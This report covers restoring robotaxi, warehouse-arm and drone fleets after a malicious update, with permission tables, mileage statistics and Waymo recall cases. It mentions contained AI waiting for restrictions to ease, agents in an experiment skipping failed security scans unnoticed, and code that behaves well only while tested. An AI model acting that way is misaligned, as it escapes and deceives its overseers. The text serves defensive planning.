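A permission may be misused long after it returns. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that AI systems that have been contained but not removed may restart as restrictions ease, and gives the hypothetical example of a program that watches the news for that moment. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but malware in a car could also behave normally until, for example, the car's speed limit is raised above 30 km/h. After every increase in permissions, operators still need a way to withdraw them quickly.

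The three sequences below apply this method to particular situations. They are inferences from the robot manuals, agent research and control engineering, not an established standard, and no operator is known to have tried them.

### A robotaxi stopped in a lane

Assume that a compromised update has reached the car, the passengers have left, and the car is standing in a live lane.

| Step | Permission and holder | Needed first | Worst harm from misuse | Withdrawal |
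|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold the brakes: safety controller | A controller the update couldn't alter | Car stays in traffic | Keep until the car must move |
| 2 | Watch from outside: remote staff with street cameras, or police | Nothing from the car | Staff misjudge the surroundings | At once |
| 3 | Send a signed "stay put" order: emergency server | A key and checking program the update couldn't alter | Car stays in traffic | Seconds |
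| 4 | Move to the kerb: person at the scene | AI driver disconnected; someone has looked under and around the car | A collision at walking pace | About a second, by braking |
| 5 | Copy memory and storage: technician with a cable | Wheels blocked, network off | Leak of passengers' video | At once, by unplugging |
| 6 | Install software and keys: technician | Evidence copied, files checked | New malware with valid keys | Hours, in a workshop |
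| 7 | Read the car's own reports: fleet server | Step 6 and a fresh attestation | Leak of the car's location | Seconds |
| 8 | Drive remotely at walking pace: trained staff | Trusted cameras, tested remote stop | About 3 metres of bad driving | 2 seconds |
| 9 | Drive itself: AI driver | Separate review of its model and maps | A crash at the permitted speed | Seconds, by the safety controller |
| 10 | Install software remotely: fleet server | Rebuilt server, new keys, successful trials | Malware in every car | Days or weeks |

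The car moves at step 4, before anyone has read its logs or replaced its software. Moving it is safer than leaving it in traffic, as long as the AI driver isn't in control. If the car has no steering wheel, a recovery truck can move it instead.

The hardest case is a car that is blocking a fire engine with nobody nearby to move it. The operator could let the AI driver creep to the kerb while the safety controller caps its speed at 5 km/h and stops it for obstacles. This gives the program most likely to be compromised write access, so it is defensible only if the controller has its own sensors and the operator can see around the car by other means. The permission should end when the car stops.

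Step 9 depends on the review of the maps and training data as well as on the car itself. A car that received clean ECU software at step 6 could still drive on a map that other compromised cars had altered. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the affected object and repairing whatever that object has influenced. Carrying passengers again is a further decision with its own stages.

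### A warehouse arm holding a load

Suppose a warehouse arm has stopped while holding a 10-kilogram box 1.5 metres above the floor, and its gripper needs power to keep hold of it. If the gripper fails, the box hits the floor at about 5.4 metres per second, nearly 20 km/h.

| Step | Permission and holder | Needed first | Worst harm from misuse | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the grip and hold the joints: safety controller | Power stays on | Load stays up | Keep until something supports the load |
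| 2 | Watch the arm: worker outside its reach | People have left the area | Worker misses a movement | At once |
| 3 | Support the box, then release the grip: workers with a lift | Network unplugged, joints mechanically held | Box falls or arm strikes someone | Emergency stop |
| 4 | Cut power to the motors: worker | Gripper empty | Arm sags if its brakes are faulty | Minutes |
| 5 | Read logs and copy storage: technician at the arm | Motors isolated | Leak of customer data | At once |
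| 6 | Install software, keys and safety limits: technician | Files checked, including for known flaws | Arm with false limits | Hours |
| 7 | Restart safety, power the joints, release the brakes, run slowly: technician | Gripper empty, area clear | Unexpected movement within the arm's reach | Emergency stop |
| 8 | Read status over the network: one trusted computer | Port updated and restricted | A path to the controls | Seconds, at the firewall |
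| 9 | Load and start programs remotely: warehouse server | Separate wired stop, successful trial with a load | Dangerous movement at full speed | Emergency stop |

Step 3 is worth planning in detail. Commanding the arm to lower the box means relying on a controller that may be running the attacker's software. Bringing a lift under the box needs no new write access for the arm, but it puts people near a machine that could still move. They should either hold the joints mechanically or raise the lift from a distance.

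Once each arm's box is down and its motors have no power, an owner with 200 arms can work through them over several days without endangering anyone, provided staff keep the motors isolated. This part of the order resembles the office sequence, except that the technician reinstalls the software before anyone relies on the status the arm reports.

### A drone in flight

| Step | Permission and holder | Needed first | Worst harm from misuse | Withdrawal |
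|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep balance: safety controller | Working motors and balance sensors | Drone falls | Impossible in the air |
| 2 | Track position from outside: spotter or radar | Nothing from the drone | Wrong landing spot | At once |
| 3 | Order a landing: pilot or emergency server | Clear ground, signed order | Landing among people or in water | Change the spot before touchdown |
| 4 | Disconnect the battery: person on the ground | Propellers stopped | Lost evidence in working memory | Minutes |
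| 5 | Copy storage, then install software and keys: technician | Propellers removed | New malware with valid keys | Hours |
| 6 | Read the drone's own reports: fleet server | Step 5 and a fresh attestation | Leak of location | Seconds |
| 7 | Hover low in a netted area: safety controller | Reports agree with outside tracking | Crash into the net | Seconds, by landing |
| 8 | Fly missions: AI driver | Separate review of model and maps; tested landing order | Crash anywhere in its permitted area | Time needed to land |
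| 9 | Install software or command several drones: fleet server | Rebuilt server, successful trials | Many drones misused together | Hours to days |

A drone's battery sets a deadline for the landing decision. Suppose it has enough charge for 8 more minutes, the nearest clear field is 500 metres away, and the drone flies at 10 metres per second. It needs 50 seconds to reach the field and another 25 seconds to descend from 50 metres at 2 metres per second. The pilot has at most 6 minutes and 45 seconds to decide, and should leave a margin for wind. A security team that wants to verify the drone's software before allowing any command will often be too slow.

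If the update also replaced the balance program, no order of restoring permissions will make the drone safe. People on the ground can only clear the area and, if they have suitable equipment, try to catch or contain the drone.

### Safety exceptions as a way in

An attacker can also study the order in which permissions return. Any permission restored early for safety reasons is a possible entry point, and an attacker might create an emergency to get it restored. For example, someone who can't forge a driving command might disable the attestation service, hoping staff will skip the check to clear a blocked road.

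Experiments on AI agents suggest that the concern is realistic. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave seven language models tasks such as uploading a file after a security scan. The simulated attacker could only make a protective step fail, not change the agent's instructions. The agent continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs when the researchers caused failures at random points instead. It still finished its task in 39 of these 50 cases, so a manager who looked only at the result would probably have noticed nothing.

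Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, lets the agent change how it meets a requirement but not skip it. If one scanner fails, the agent may use another, but software outside the agent checks for a valid scan immediately before the upload. Ma and colleagues counted 97 violations in 288 runs without this enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. In separate scripted tests, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on permission that had since expired or changed. A fleet operator could follow the same rule. If attestation is down, a technician can read the car's storage chip instead, but nobody may clear the car without one of the two checks.

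The tests covered files, uploads and databases, where an agent that runs out of safe options can stop. Ma and colleagues regard stopping as the correct result, but a drone in that position can't simply stop. Its last resort is landing, which has to work even if every server and every check has failed. An attacker who jams the drone's connection may therefore be able to force it down, steal the parcel or keep the whole fleet grounded. That is a real harm, though much smaller than letting the attacker choose where the drone flies.

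Designers can limit the damage by deciding in advance what happens when each check fails. A car should refuse to drive if the program that verifies driving permission is missing, but it should still brake if the program that verifies braking permission is missing. These responses need testing, because failed checks often do the opposite of what was intended. One of Jarmak's systems was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking anything when a program it needed was missing.

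Jarmak recommends testing permissions in both directions, which suits emergency permissions well. The team checks that the emergency login can do the intended action and that the system refuses neighbouring ones. For example, an emergency server that can order a car to pull over should fail if it tries to raise the speed limit. The team has to repeat the test whenever a role or connection changes. Emergency permissions should also expire when the machine reaches a safe state, and using one should never count as evidence for granting the next.

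### Whether a simple ladder is better in a crisis

A ladder of three rungs is easy to remember at two in the morning, when 800 cars are blocking streets. Staff who have to work out arrows and worst cases under that pressure will make mistakes, so a cruder method that gives a roughly right answer may be better.

Nobody has compared the two approaches for robot fleets, so the objection can't be dismissed. Operators can address it by doing the analysis beforehand. *Clawed and Dangerous* argues that designers should specify recovery when they deploy a system rather than improvise it after an incident. They can then turn the graph into a few short checklists. A robotaxi company might need one for moving cars, one for cars stopped in traffic and one for parked cars, with a name or role beside each step. During an incident, staff would only have to identify the car's situation and start at the right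 step.

When a situation doesn't match a checklist, the safety controller should keep control by default, nobody should get more than the power to order a safe stop, and a named person should decide what happens next. That person needs enough information to judge requests for access and the technical ability to refuse them. Jarmak warns that people who receive a stream of nearly identical requests learn to approve them by reflex, so the company should ask for one decision about a group of similar cars rather than 800 decisions about individual cars.

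Operators also need to practise using their checklists. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers from the US standards agency, builds its recovery method around attack scenarios, and fleet operators could rehearse with scenarios too. NIST separately advises owners of control systems to store hashes of their backups, check them before restoring, and practise restoring on equipment that isn't in use. A robotaxi company could reserve a few cars for this. A rehearsal would show how long it takes to withdraw each permission, and those times could replace the estimates in the tables above.

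The order used for office systems is good enough for some machines. A warehouse robot that stands empty on a level floor, with its motor isolated, needs no emergency write access, so its owner can follow that order with one change. The change is to reinstall the software before trusting anything the robot reports.

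## Returning the fleet to service in stages

A workshop can reinstall a robotaxi's software in a few hours, but the company then needs weeks or months of driving to find out whether the car is fit to carry passengers. Developers of driverless cars already test new software in stages, and a repaired fleet can go through the same stages. No company is known to have done this after a malicious update, so the evidence comes from fleets that returned to service after ordinary faults. The best-documented case is Waymo's attempts in 2026 to bring its cars back to US freeways.

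### From simulation to passengers

Each stage gives the AI driver more control or puts more people near it.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Changes in behaviour across thousands of recorded and invented scenes | Nobody |
| AI driver running without control | Disagreements with the person who is driving | Nobody, if its commands can't reach the wheels |
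| Closed course | Faults in braking, steering and stop orders | Test staff |
| Public roads, human at the wheel | Mistakes around real traffic | Staff and the public |
| Driverless, no passengers | Problems that a human driver had been covering up | The public |
| Passengers | Problems with pick-ups, drop-offs and riders in distress | Riders and the public |

Simulation is unusually informative after an attack because engineers know what the result should be. Version 43 of the braking software is version 41 with a security fix, so both versions should produce the same braking commands when run on recordings made before the attack, except where the fix applies. Engineers can run the same test on an AI driver restored from before the compromise, which should repeat its original decisions apart from small rounding differences. They should explain any other difference before the car moves.

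In the second stage, a person drives while the AI driver runs in shadow mode. The safety controller has to block the AI driver's commands, since malware could ignore a setting in the AI driver's own software. The car goes where the person steers it, so engineers never see what the AI driver's choices would have led to.

On a closed course, staff can set up the scenes that matter most, such as a stopped school bus or a row of cones. They can also test the recovery by checking that the car stops when it receives a signed stop order, that it rejects version 42, and that its brakes work as they did before the attacker controlled them.

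A human at the wheel protects well against a car that hesitates or picks the wrong lane, but much less well against malicious code. At 100 km/h, a program that steered hard could put the car over the lane line in about 0.6 seconds, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 42 metres before touching the controls. The safety controller should therefore limit how sharply the AI driver can steer during this stage. Testing should also begin on slow streets, because a car at 30 km/h has about an eleventh of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h.

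Empty driverless cars are as dangerous to pedestrians as full ones, but they can brake harder, and nobody is trapped inside if they stop in a bad place.

A warehouse can use a shorter series, with robots running empty in closed aisles, then carrying loads, then working beside people. Drones have no real equivalent of a human at the wheel, because a pilot on the ground depends on the radio link and the drone's own data. Their middle stages therefore have to be flights inside a netted area and then over empty land.

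### Small groups and narrow limits

In a staged release, a few machines get the software first and the rest follow in steps, so that a fault appears while few machines have it. Waymo released its fix for the school-bus fault this way, updating all 3,067 affected cars in increments between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, before the release was complete.

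After an ordinary fault, it is reasonable to repair cars in stages and let the rest keep running the faulty software, since a bad repair could be worse than the original problem. After a compromised update, cars waiting for their turn should stay parked, because they would otherwise be running the attacker's software.

The school-bus fault seems to have got through a staged release. It came with software dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September. The cars already had a feature that made them move on when they seemed to be blocking a bus, and a change in how the AI driver predicted other road users' behaviour triggered it at the wrong moment. The dates suggest that a smaller group of cars used the release for over three weeks before the broad deployment without a known failure, but a small group meets few stopped school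 buses.

The first group returned to service should be a random sample of cleared cars that includes every hardware version and every city. A hand-picked group of the newest cars in the best-mapped district would have a better record, but that record would be weaker evidence of how the rest of the fleet will perform.

An operator can also limit the operating domain, beginning with slow roads near the depot in dry daylight. It should widen one limit at a time. If it adds rain and freeways in the same week and the cars start braking late, engineers won't know which change to reverse.

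### What a clean run can show

Repaired cars that drive n miles without a failure could still have a true failure rate above zero. If failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

To show a rate below one failure per 100,000 miles, a fleet therefore needs about 300,000 miles without a failure. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the fleet needs about 474,000 miles. The operator should set the target before the run starts, or it will be tempted to stop counting when the figures look good. The count also has to start again whenever engineers change the driving software.

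Small groups gather this evidence slowly. If each car drives 200 miles a day, 10 cars need 150 days to cover 300,000 miles, 100 cars need 15 days, and 3,871 cars need less than half a day. The smallest group is the safest but also the slowest, so an operator can't require the full 300,000 miles at every stage.

One compromise is for each step to cover as many miles as all the driving before it. After n miles without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the next n miles could include about three failures. The plausible worst case therefore stays at about three failures per step, however large the fleet has become. That may be acceptable for scraped bumpers, but not for hitting pedestrians. For serious harm, the operator has to watch for milder events that tend to come before it, such as hard braking or cars clipping cones.

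The mileage that regulators require is modest by this measure. For ordinary cars, California DMV requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to carry the public. Even with no failures in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on the failure rate would be one per 17,000 miles. To add a new type of road to its permit, a company needs 25,000 test miles, according to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A run of that length without failures would support a limit of only one failure per 8,300 miles. The state also reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe.

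A fleet can't drive enough miles during a staged return to show that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads. That would take 300 million miles without a death, and California Assembly Transportation Committee staff counted only 61.5 million miles of Waymo driving from 2023 onwards.

### Clean miles and a hidden trigger

The 3/n rule assumes that later driving will resemble the test. An attacker can break that assumption, for example with code that drives normally throughout February and acts maliciously on 1 March.

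If the trigger is an object, the same formula gives the chance of meeting it by accident. A pattern that turns up once per 100,000 miles would have a 95% chance of appearing during a 300,000-mile run. But the attacker can pick a pattern that never otherwise occurs on real roads, then hold it up beside the road once the whole fleet is back in service.

Malicious code could also identify which stage a car is in, because the car's software usually detects whether someone is in the driver's seat, whether passengers are on board and whether the car is in driverless mode. The code could then do nothing harmful until the last stage begins.

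Cars running the same code can all misbehave at the same moment, so a failure rate per mile is the wrong measure of a compromised update. A thousand cars braking at once on freeways would count as a single event in the statistics.

Simulation helps a little in detecting tampering. Engineers can set the clock forward by a year, simulate passengers on board, and place the car in every city the company serves, which would catch crude triggers for hidden malicious behavior. A clean run on the road is good evidence about ordinary driving, but to deal with tampering, an operator still has to discard suspect models and check the software on each car.

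### Waymo's return to the freeways

Waymo's freeway record includes faults but no known attack. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It began with selected riders, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone, and on 19 April five more cars made similar errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing, records that the company's Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

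Even after the improvement, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both. Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a work zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News that the car sped up and he thought they would die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

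The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Rides on city streets continued, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars.

Waymo began installing repaired software on 16 June. The new version was better at recognising freeway work zones, prioritised avoiding them over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

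Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, four days before the last car was repaired. The cars drove on freeways for about five weeks before public riders returned on 29 July. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Phoenix came first, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, and that riders joined an "interest list" and waited for approval. The recall filing doesn't give the cars' mileage during those five weeks or identify who was on board.

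On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

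On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo says the work-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

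The ban moved Waymo's freeway programme back from the last stage to the fourth, which comes before both driverless stages. Under the ban, the company can't run driverless cars on California freeways, even empty ones.

### What the July return missed

Waymo's filing describes what the repair changed but not the standards the cars had to meet before carrying riders again. No public document explains what caused the November incidents.

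Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the company as resuming freeway service in July "including areas with construction", the condition that had caused the failures. Waymo could instead have reopened freeways but excluded every stretch with known roadworks for some months while specialists drove those stretches.

Miles driven are also a poor test for this fault, because a car can cover thousands of miles of open freeway without having to recognise a closure. To show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures they meet, a company needs about 3,000 encounters with closures and no wrong entries. Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure isn't limited to freeways.

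The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent, and these were not. Five cars failed on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at one closure in November. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so 50 cars passing one closure safely is much weaker evidence than safe passes at 50 separate closures.

Each repair also seems to have targeted the most recent failure. In April the cars ignored closure signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones. The June software responded better to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them, so the improvement wouldn't have applied if no roadworks were nearby. The DMV now wants evidence about construction zones, emergency vehicles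 and other road hazards before it lifts the ban, a wider range than the recall covered.

An attacker would make this last gap worse. A company that has repaired a malicious update will naturally test for the behaviour it saw, but an intruder who left something else behind would have made it behave differently.

### When to stop the return

The operator should decide in advance which events will halt the return. Any sign of an attacker should stop the whole release and bring in every car running that software. These signs include a software fingerprint that no longer matches, a command nobody sent, or two cars making the same unexplained movement at the same time. Ordinary driving failures can count toward a limit, and a fleet that exceeds it should go back to the last stage that could have caught the problem.

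When a failure depends on location, the operator can act after the first car fails. If one car ends up among traffic cones, the fleet server could close that stretch of road to the others within seconds. This might have kept the second and third cars out of the Burlingame closure, provided the first car detected its error.

Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after the seven incursions in May, but its November pause came six days after the Burlingame incident, on the day of the state's order. A six-day delay would be far too long after a compromise, so the clearest warning signs should halt the fleet automatically.

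### Limits before a repair, and Cruise's slower return

An operator that doesn't yet have a repair can reduce the danger by restricting where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It filed a recall over the flooding problem in May, while the final repair was still in development.

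The limits came quickly, but they depended on predicting where the water would be. In May, several Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas that month, according to CBS News.

Zoox had an easier case in June 2026, when one of its empty robotaxis drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene. The company first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released new software to all the affected cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). With only 105 cars in the recall, Zoox would have gained little by dividing them into groups.

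Limits like these are useful when the operator is restoring clean software and wants any remaining problem to appear at 30 km/h rather than at full speed, but they don't make suspect software safe to run.

Cruise restarted from a much earlier stage. After the 2023 crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, it stopped driverless operations across the United States, and California withdrew its permits for public service and driverless testing. In spring 2024 it resumed in Phoenix with people driving the cars by hand to gather road information. Within weeks it moved to supervised driving, with the AI driver in control and a person ready to take over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides for the public.

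Cruise had lost its regulators' trust, which a software repair couldn't restore, but its hand-driven stage would still be worth copying after a compromise. It lets a company rebuild its maps and collect new sensor recordings while the AI driver is disconnected, so neither depends on data that compromised cars uploaded. This stage is also expensive, and Cruise's end shows that a company can run out of money or patience before the last stage.

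### Who decides when the cars return

Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways in June and July 2026. It had imposed the pause, so it could end it.

Under a federal recall, a company must report a safety defect and repair it, but it can put cars back on the road before the paperwork is complete. Waymo resumed freeway driving a week before it sent the amended filing that described the repair. In the school-bus case, it had updated every car by 17 November 2025 and decided on the recall on 2 December. The regulator, NHTSA, can press for missing information, and after the flooding recall it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

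If the state DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict a fleet immediately, and it can also require a person in each car. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To end the restriction, the company must submit data showing how it corrected the problem. The rules set no minimum mileage, so the DMV has wide discretion over what data is enough.

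The DMV can also immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. This makes an honest recall filing riskier for a company, though hiding safety information is also a ground for suspension.

The state's rules favour companies that restrict their own operations early. A company needs approval before it adds a road type, enters a new area, raises its cars' maximum speed by more than 15 mph or drops a weather restriction listed in its permit. But it apparently needs no approval to resume something it stopped doing if the permit still allows it.

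Adding territory can be slow because a robotaxi company also answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which controls whether it may charge fares. The DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Waymo then asked the commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to accept a new passenger safety plan for the larger domain. The commission approved the request effective 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (CPUC, 2026).

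### What the rules provide for a malicious update

None of these powers depends on what caused the danger. The DMV could restrict a hacked fleet as an imminent hazard, as it restricted Waymo's. California's deployment rules contain no procedure for a malicious update, however. They require a company to certify that its cars meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyberattacks, and to cover cybersecurity in its safety case, but they don't specify what evidence would show that an intruder no longer has access.

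The state requires advance approval for some changes, but not for new software. A company can therefore replace the AI driver in every car overnight, as long as the cars stay within their permitted limits. This helps when cars urgently need a clean version, but no regulator checks the software first.

The rules on old software are stricter for cars that other people own. The manufacturer must prevent the automated driving system from operating on public roads until the car has installed the available updates that it has fully validated. After an attack, this would keep unrepaired cars from driving themselves.

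The DMV can also ask for details of an incident, including the software version each car was running, and submitting incorrect information is grounds for suspension. After a compromise, a company should tell the state which records it has checked against sources outside the cars and which it has only copied from the cars.

Federal law treats software and software updates as motor vehicle equipment, according to JD Supra, so a defective update can be subject to a recall. It is less clear whether the recall process covers security weaknesses. Under guidance that NHTSA proposed in 2016, a vulnerability affecting a car's critical safety systems might require a recall, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*. In the final version, NHTSA left comments on cybersecurity for later guidance but did not give up its authority over the subject.

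Congress may add to this with the SELF DRIVE Act, which, as introduced, would include cybersecurity requirements in new safety standards for automated driving systems (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In June, Holland & Knight (2026) called it the leading bill on autonomous vehicles in the current Congress.

An operator should agree with its regulators, before any attack, on what would be required to lift a restriction imposed after one. Earlier pauses ended based on data about how the cars drove. After a compromise, the regulator would also need proof of what software the cars were running and who could still change it.
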